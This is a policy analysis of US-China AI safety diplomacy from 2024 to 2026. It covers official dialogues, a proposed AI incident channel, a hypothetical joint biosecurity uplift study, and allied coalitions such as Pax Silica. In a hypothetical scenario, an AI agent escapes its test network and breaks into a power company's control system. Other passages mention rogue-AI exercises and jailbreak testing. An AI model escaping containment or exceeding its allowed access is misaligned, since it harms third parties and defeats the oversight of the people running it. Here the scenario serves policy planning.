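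According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the fifth IDAIS meeting turned to misuse. Participants warned that people with very little technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological dangers would soon follow. They asked states to commit to coordinated prevention.

The scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. Expressing enthusiasm at a meeting doesn't commit a government to anything, and IDAIS does not point to a law or treaty that followed. The documents also come from a small, overlapping group of people. All four IDAIS founders sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, Bengio co-wrote the Bucknall paper, and Saad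 Siddiqui, a lead author on both studies described above, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it looks.

### An exchange on biological misuse

Rivals share a strong interest in preventing biological weapons, but the information involved is dangerous. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, an American security organisation, warns that AI could help a malicious person find knowledge and solve practical problems, and might eventually help design pathogens worse than any in nature. According to the Singapore Consensus, by 2026 several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and others were about to release similarly capable models with open weights.

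Suppose the American and Chinese governments want to know whether one such open-weight model would help a novice. They must first agree on what to measure, because a test for forbidden content and a test of practical help could produce opposite results. They choose an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Experts from both countries write a protocol that specifies a harmless laboratory task requiring similar skills, the time allowed, the scoring, and the result that would count as alarming.

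Each country then runs the study at home with 80 volunteers, half of whom can use the model. In this invented example, 10 of the 40 people with the model succeed in the first country, compared with 4 of the 40 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the model may have made no difference. If the second country gets the same result, the two can pool their data because they used the same method. The interval then narrows to between about 3 and 27 points, which gives them fairly good evidence that the model helps, evidence neither had alone.

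Each side learns whether the model is dangerous and whether its own tests had missed something. Each also has things to keep back:

- questions and answers about real pathogens, which could serve as instructions;
- its best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which might improve the other side's products;
- the biological threats that its own defences could not handle.

The harmless task protects the first of these. Running the study at home protects the second and third, because each government sends its partner only the totals. If the governments later want to use real questions, early trials suggest that software can run a test without revealing the test data to the other side. Even the totals carry some risk, since a state that wanted a biological weapon could use them to measure which models were most useful. Reporting only whether the result passed the agreed threshold would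 give that state less information.

If one country's testers are worse at drawing out what the model can do, their study will understate the danger, and secrecy may keep the other country from realising why. The protocol could require both countries to use a minimum list of published techniques, though each would still keep its best ones to itself.

Closed models are much harder to study jointly. Each country can run the study on its own copy of an open-weight model, but a closed model's developer would have to either let foreign testers in, risking theft or tampering, or ask them to trust its own results. The exchange would be lopsided, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. American and British government testers have examined closed models together, but their countries are allies. Even two American companies have found it difficult to arrange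 such tests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

### Talking and spying

Critics of dialogue with a rival say the other side uses it to gather intelligence, and some American supporters say the US can benefit from doing the same. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, and that without them it would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to send only delegates who know very little about China's AI work.

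Some of what each side learns about the other can benefit both. The Open Skies flights were a form of agreed spying meant to make surprises less likely. If an American learns in conversation that Chinese laboratories also worry about losing control of AI, cooperation becomes easier. But information about an unrepaired flaw in the other side's systems is most useful to someone who intends to exploit it.

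Existing safeguards deal mainly with people and institutions. Universities check a partner's identity, military links and presence on sanctions lists, and companies report certain foreign investments. Bucknall and colleagues observe that few of these rules cover what a particular kind of AI research would reveal. A written agenda, a list of forbidden subjects and participants without access to secret work can reduce the danger in a dialogue.

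The talks can be useful despite these limits. R. David Edelman has spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) he describes shared concerns about cyberattacks and biological misuse. But such talks are unlikely to reveal whether a rival has a hidden AI programme, because the rival's government is least likely to send the people who know.

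## What have the United States and China agreed?

Between May 2024 and early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments confirmed two official dialogues on AI, an understanding about nuclear weapons, and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Most of what the public knows comes from the separate statements each government issued after a meeting. The governments have probably agreed on a promise if both statements include it, but if only one government reports it, the other may not feel bound by it.

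### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold formal AI talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both acknowledged that AI brings great opportunities and serious risks, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American limits on chip sales.

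The two governments had also sent different kinds of people. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs, a regional department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included science, industry and internet agencies. China seems to have valued the talks partly for steadying its overall relationship with the United States, as it had with earlier climate talks. The White House and the State Department treated the AI talks as a specialised channel for managing risk.

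The one concrete result came six months later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met for the last time, in Lima, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese experts also treat this as an existing consensus, so the evidence for it isn't only American. In 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described it as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

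The understanding covers only the decision to launch, not the use of AI to detect an incoming attack or choose targets. A president who personally ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system would not violate it. It also includes no way to check what either country has built into its command systems.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) reviewed the Geneva talks and called their outcomes modest. By then the channel had lapsed. The two governments had agreed to a second round but did not hold it before President Trump returned to office. Asia Society reports that neither the channel nor the State Department post that had helped lead it survived the change of government. The new administration showed little enthusiasm for safety talks and dealt with China mainly over chips.

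### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, China Daily). The White House had not formally announced anything by then, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both described the discussions in interviews. None of these official accounts mentions a signed agreement on AI safety.

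Bessent sounded more committed than Trump. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that setting them was "a little hard" while the countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He described Anthropic's Mythos model as a "step function jump" in ability and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google.

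Chinese officials gave no details of the agenda. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published soon after the summit. That could cover far more than keeping models from terrorists. Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

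### Washington, September 2026

The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. In the same report, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed on 24 September that the dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

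Economic officials were now running the talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had led them in Geneva. Trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, which may help the AI dialogue continue. But putting them in charge may also lead the two governments to trade AI safety for concessions on tariffs or chips, or to suspend the dialogue when a trade dispute escalates.

When Xi's visit ended, each government published its own account. The table compares the wording on AI in the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The fact sheet's wording is as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

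| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or "SI" | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

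The accounts differ only on what to call AI. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, and the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use it. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also attributed this claim to the United States. Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". In November, its Chinese-language account of the next summit used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's, so China evidently had not adopted the American term for its own use.

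Most researchers use "superintelligence" in the much narrower sense given earlier. In an emergency, an official who understood "SI incidents" that way might decide that a runaway hacking program did not qualify.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported plans to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These communications would be separate from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident might require both.

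### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Her answer is consistent with the talks moving from diplomats to trade officials.

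About a month later, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation, that work on a new round of talks had begun. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported his remark under a headline that the two countries had launched the round. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still due, and a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November described them as set for that month. It is unclear whether officials met in the last week of November and, if they did, who attended.

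### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Later in the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

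The first rule would apply to a single drone choosing a target, but the second would allow that drone to fire by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima understanding, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendations without reading them is still involved.

According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent may have been applying the general principle of human control to weapons, or the presidents may have discussed weapons without China reporting it. Until China confirms a military commitment, the safest reading is that both governments support human control of AI in principle and only the United States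 has described a rule for armed forces.

Trump, Xi and President Putin did not mention AI in the declaration they issued in Shenzhen, although a stronger agreement on nuclear weapons had seemed possible. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) ("Media: China, Russia and the US try to reach agreement on AI in the nuclear field") cited a South China Morning Post report that officials from the three countries were discussing the role of AI in nuclear command and control. In the declaration, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

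Trump and Xi also agreed to write an action plan for a stable relationship, which could add detail to the AI commitments. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel has to specify

Bessent has said that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

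Chinese negotiators appear to know that these details matter. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian cites a person involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific issues in November. It suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

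In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent that searches for software flaws. The agent gets out of its test network and breaks into the control system of a power company in southern China. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers in a week when both navies are exercising near Taiwan. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have warned that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

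A working channel might handle the incident like this:

1. The company notices the breach, cuts off the agent's access to compute, and calls an American duty officer within an hour.
2. Within another hour, the duty officer sends a written message to a Chinese counterpart. It explains that a company's agent caused the intrusion, lists the servers it used, gives the exact time of the shutdown, and promises an update in four hours.
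3. Chinese engineers check whether the traffic from those servers stopped at that time.
4. They ask how the agent got in, so that they can close the gap and look for copies it may have left behind.

Each step depends on a decision the two governments would have to make in advance. The first requires the company to report the breach quickly, even though it may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, because a channel between governments is of little use if the American government learns of it from the news. The second requires a trained person at each end at all hours, with authority to send and receive warnings without waiting for a minister.

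The definition of an incident also matters. If the channel covers only "loss of control", the American officer might wait for proof that nobody had ordered the attack, which could take days. In RAND's Los Angeles exercise, described earlier, the players had to decide how to treat China before they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. A definition based on visible effects would be quicker to use. For example, each government could promise to report any unauthorised activity by an AI system in the other's power, water, financial or military networks. A low threshold would produce many false alarms, so the governments would probably also need to separate urgent warnings from routine reports.

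The fourth step is the hardest because, to help the power company, the Americans may have to reveal a software flaw that nobody has repaired and that their own intelligence agencies may want to keep using. They could keep the flaw secret and share only signs that the agent has been there, but then a second agent could get in the same way. Neither side needs to hand over the model or explain how it was trained.

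The Chinese officials must also decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had ordered the attack could call it an accident and stop it at the promised time. Company records would be better evidence, particularly if China could question the engineers.

Whether to warn China about the accident depends on how likely China is to believe the warning. Suppose that admitting the accident would do the United States 5 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that China treating it as a deliberate attack would do 50. If the Americans stay silent, there is a 30% chance that China will trace the intrusion and respond as if to an attack, so the average harm is 15. If they give a warning and there is a 10% chance that China will not believe it, the average harm is 5 + 5, or 10, so they should warn. If the chance of disbelief rises to 25%, the average harm from warning rises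 to 17.5 and silence is less harmful. A government that has used the channel to lie makes later honest warnings less likely, including its own.

Open-weight models raise a different problem. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals. The Chinese developer cannot see what they are doing or switch the model off. If each government has to report only incidents that its own companies discover, nobody in China would know there was anything to report. The American government would have to contact China, and the most useful reply might be technical advice on how the model behaves.

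### Would anyone pick up the phone?

Journalists have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Crisis communication between the American and Chinese militaries is a closer comparison, and its record is discouraging. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. But China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts only in November 2023.

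In 2023, Chinese defence officials said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, so the equipment was not the problem. If Beijing regards a call as a favour to Washington, or as a way of excusing American behaviour, it has a reason to refuse calls during a crisis.

An AI channel might do better because the country receiving a warning usually gains most from it. A power company under attack needs to know which servers to block, even if its government distrusts the country sending the warning. The channel could also connect technical staff, who can exchange such information without a political conversation. Regular use would help too, because offices that exchange minor reports every month are more likely to respond to a serious one. The main danger is that either government might close the channel in protest, as China did with the military dialogues.

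### What should the dialogue cover?

Brookings favours a modest technical exchange. It points out that the governments still have to settle who attends, how to treat open-source models, whether China may use American models, how the talks relate to chip controls, and when to bring in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment also rejects a grand bargain, a single deal to settle many disputes at once.

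In May, the Chinese expert Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She prefers narrow projects such as exchanges on testing methods, joint or parallel crisis exercises, common terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published in September, she called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

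Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes extending the nuclear understanding to Russia, Britain and France, and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the countries would have to agree which uses are forbidden. He also suggests discussing employment, climate change and public health. Those subjects are less sensitive, but they could easily fill the agenda of a dialogue that meets only a few times a year.

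Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned with who writes the rules. She supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people. Her position could clash with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The surest way to do that is to withhold the models' weights, which would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

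Cai and Yuyuan Tantian both want more countries to have a say in AI governance. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead the world towards an effective system. These positions are compatible if the two countries first reach an agreement between themselves and then open it to others, but not if the other countries expect to help write it.

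Others in China doubt that Washington is sincere. A critic named Chen told Asia Times that the United States would not compromise on what China really wants, including access to technology and looser export controls. He called the American approach a tactic for the midterm elections in early November and predicted that efforts to contain China would become more obvious afterwards. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The timing fits his prediction, but the decision followed a spying scandal involving the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, so it is weak evidence that the talks were only a tactic.

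Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the governments from warning each other about accidents to preventing them, and would require them to influence how companies in both countries work. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow, but that California could begin by building trust and a framework for others to adopt.

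## What do partnerships among allies offer, and what do they cost?

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed an accord to protect AI technology and its supply chains. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a response in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes the Financial Times as describing the accord as an effort to "protect AI supply chains from China". The United States was talking to China about shared dangers while organising its partners to stay ahead of China. These policies can support each other, because a coalition with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind, but they can also conflict if China feels surrounded and so has more reason to race.

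### Why form a coalition?

The United States cannot control the supply of advanced chips on its own, because it depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. If it stops American companies from selling chipmaking tools to China while Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling theirs, the American companies lose business with little effect on China. Christopher Landau, the American deputy secretary of state, said in June that "No single nation holds every link", according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

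Allies can also stop restricted chips from reaching China through other countries. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, an American technology policy expert, says that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face new American curbs because they served as transshipment networks. Singapore was a founding member of the main American-led coalition, so membership alone does not prevent transshipment. Customs officers still have to inspect cargo and share what they find.

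If five allied countries host copies of a valuable model, a thief only needs to break into the least protected data centre. Shared security standards and warnings therefore protect every member. But a coalition that spreads advanced chips and models to more countries also creates more places to steal them from.

A coalition can offer outsiders chips, models and investment in return for accepting its rules. Most countries lose little by accepting because they are too far behind to win an AI race, but China has much more to give up.

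Anthropic's Dario Amodei combined these arguments in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking tools. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

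In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put more weight on what a lead could do for safety. He argued that withholding chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He also wanted limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens. By September he was calling for pacing the frontier, as described earlier. As with Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead," though, nothing in the entente itself obliges the leader to use its lead for safety.

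Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, addressed this problem in *Chips for Peace* (July 2024). The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards against military use. Members of O'Keefe's coalition would make three linked commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce risks to public safety and global security.
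- They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
- They would stop non-members from undercutting the other two commitments, for example through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. A government can regulate its companies more strictly if it knows that less careful foreign developers cannot get the chips to overtake them. Outsiders are more likely to tolerate the controls if they receive some of the benefits. Without the domestic rules, however, the coalition would protect its members' lead and share systems that developers were not required to make safe.

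The race model of Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much sharing might be needed, assuming that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A laggard 0.1 behind on the model's scale will match the leader's pause once the loser of a race that ends safely is guaranteed about 21% of the value of winning. For a laggard 0.2 behind, the share is about 34%. A coalition with a bigger lead must offer more, because the laggard is less likely to win a careful race. Even these figures may be too low for the entente, because a state that pauses in the model still has a chance of winning, whereas Amodei's bargain would require adversaries to give up the contest.

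### What does Pax Silica require?

Pax Silica is the US State Department's coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It calls itself a "positive-sum" partnership against "coercive dependencies", according to the encyclopedia article *Pax Silica*. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology policy institute ITIF, counts seven founding signatories in December 2025 and a total of 25 by August 2026. The founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

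The coalition grew considerably in June, when ten new signatories joined, including the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The coalition's members and associates now include the homes of ASML, TSMC and the leading memory makers.

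These partnerships impose light obligations. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* "encourage" joint work across the supply chain, intend to strengthen economic and security cooperation, and will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. They recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government with its own export rules. The declaration sets no conditions for joining, no penalties and no procedure for settling disputes. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, describes the non-binding declaration mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, and as containing no new chip policy.

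Pax Silica's signatories come closest to a safety duty when they recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity. They do not promise to test models, report accidents or regulate developers. Pax Silica has weak versions of the *Chips for Peace* promises to share technology and keep it from outsiders, but it lacks the promise to regulate AI at home.

Public money is also limited. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. That is about 0.04% of what America's biggest technology companies are expected to spend on compute clusters this year, though officials hope to attract private and sovereign investors. In August the department invited bids for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not establish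 how much of the fund Congress had provided or officials had spent, and had found no confirmed recipient for the Panama project (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Bean argued in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that concrete investments or a line in the federal budget would make the initiative more credible.

### Does the November accord belong to Pax Silica?

Officials signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica retreat convened by Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative. Helberg called the accord historic because Pax Silica's partners had agreed to treat the security of AI technology and its infrastructure as a shared responsibility.

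Early reports disagreed about the number of signatories. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) described a "nine-government effort", and the South Korean news site iNews24 listed nine countries, leaving out Singapore. Both were relaying the Financial Times. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names ten countries, including Singapore, and Bureaucracy Times gives the same list. The ten are the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week, but it is unclear whether they did.

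The signatories promise stronger protection for sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. The Russian agency Sputnik reports that the declaration covers software, materials, components and know-how, as well as ports, communications, energy supplies and the digital platforms that run them. The governments proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience.

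None of the groups is specifically about AI safety, although the last could help protect models from theft. Preventing theft matters for safety because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, but it does nothing about accidents or loss of control in the laboratory that built the model. The declaration also doesn't specify how the governments will carry out or fund their promises.

### Selling the American stack

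President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, in an executive order titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The programme promotes sales and has no member states. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support. Other agencies can then support these with loans, guarantees, investment, insurance and feasibility studies. The order does not set aside money for this.

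| | Who takes part | What they must do | Public money | AI safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Nothing binding; cooperate on supply chains and technology protection | $250 million intended; spending unconfirmed | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten Pax Silica members | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure; set up working groups | No separate fund reported | None reported |
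| AI Exports Program | Companies chosen by the Commerce Department | Offer a full package and obey American export rules | Loans and other support, with no fixed total | Security measures for models and systems, but no tests for catastrophic risks |

Washington could use the exports programme to enforce safety rules. A government that helps finance a foreign data centre can require the owner to guard model weights, report serious incidents and accept outside testing. The 2025 order requires companies to address cybersecurity, but it does not require buyers to promise that the systems they build or run will pass any safety test. Washington would probably be reluctant to impose such conditions if it thought customers would turn to cheaper Chinese models instead.

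### The testing institutes

Allies do most of their joint work on AI safety through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes are government teams that study and test advanced models. They agreed to work together on research, testing methods and guidance, but they did not commit to blocking models that fail a test.

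In 2025 the British and American institutes and the group itself all dropped the word "safety" from their names, and their aims changed too. In February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and concentrated on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June the American institute became CAISI, which tests for national security risks and is also supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

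The network's first three joint exercises were mostly about how to test models. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts not in a text it had been given. Institutes in different countries need to know whether they will get the same result from the same model before they can rely on one another's tests.

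*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the Singapore-led exercise of February 2025. Participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They tested safeguards against crime, privacy violations, copyright violations and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They also had another AI model grade the answers and compared its grades with those of human reviewers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grades both varied with the language and the type of harm.

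This finding is useful because a developer that tests mainly in English may wrongly conclude that its model is safe everywhere. One government could not easily discover this alone, since few institutes have staff who speak all ten languages.

In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of cyberattack skills. The participants were more interested in problems with the tests than in the scores, because methods for testing agents were still new. The published reports of the last two exercises do not name the United States among the participants, which is a serious gap in a network meant to examine frontier models.

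These exercises are good evidence that allies can test models together, but little evidence of whether governments will act on the results. The network has testing skills but no control over chips or exports. Most of its members have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, directly or through the European Union. Pax Silica's members have influence over both chips and exports, but they have no agreed tests.

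### Does a bloc make outsiders race?

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by repeating that countries should not form "exclusive blocs" in AI. Science and Technology Daily added that China would not surrender control over critical technologies. Both have an interest in making allied cooperation look aggressive, but their complaint fits the trust dilemma. A government that thinks its rival is trying to weaken it permanently has little reason to expect restraint.

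American officials have sometimes encouraged this reading. In August the State Department prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of its statement on AI opportunity, a separate document from the June summit. The letter would tell them to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). By then Beijing was building its own international AI organisation, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement in July.

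The physicist Max Tegmark raised a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), a reply to Amodei, arguing that an entente racing to build AGI would probably lose control of it, so neither side would win. If he is right, adding more democracies to the race does not help. Amodei's later idea of using the lead to work on safety is a partial answer, but it depends on the coalition slowing down before it reaches dangerous systems, which no member of Pax Silica has promised to do.

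Supporters of a coalition can reply that China would seek technological independence anyway. China was subsidising its chip industry long before Pax Silica existed, so it is unclear whether the coalition caused its present efforts. How far chip controls have changed Chinese behaviour is a separate and much disputed question. An ally can also keep working with both sides. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the November accord, but also hosted the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, to which Chinese researchers contributed. Working with both sides would be harder if every country had to choose one.

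Another reply is that allies can agree on standards first and open them to rivals later. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit missile exports, began in 1987 with seven Western-aligned countries, and Russia joined in 1995. China applied in 2004, but members doubted its export controls and did not admit it. A club can therefore admit a former adversary, but meeting its standards does not guarantee admission.

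This approach is more promising for some kinds of cooperation than for others. The institutes could publish a method for testing AI agents, and Chinese testers could adopt it without joining anything. Members could also promise chips or market access to any country that met written safety conditions. But a promise to keep sensitive technology away from a hostile state is much harder to extend to that state. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no conditions for joining. If allies want Beijing to believe that it could join, they should write down the conditions before they need China's agreement.

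### Can members rely on the leader?

In early June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic then cut off both models worldwide without warning. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that India raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit later that month. S. Krishnan, who led India's delegation, said American officials had mentioned that access would not be cut off once they had provided it.

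Krishnan called this "an assurance", but only the Indian side described it publicly. In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he put it differently, saying that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue." The United States would presumably decide who remained a trusted partner. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that Helberg described a gradual release of models to such partners, and that India is investing in its own AI.

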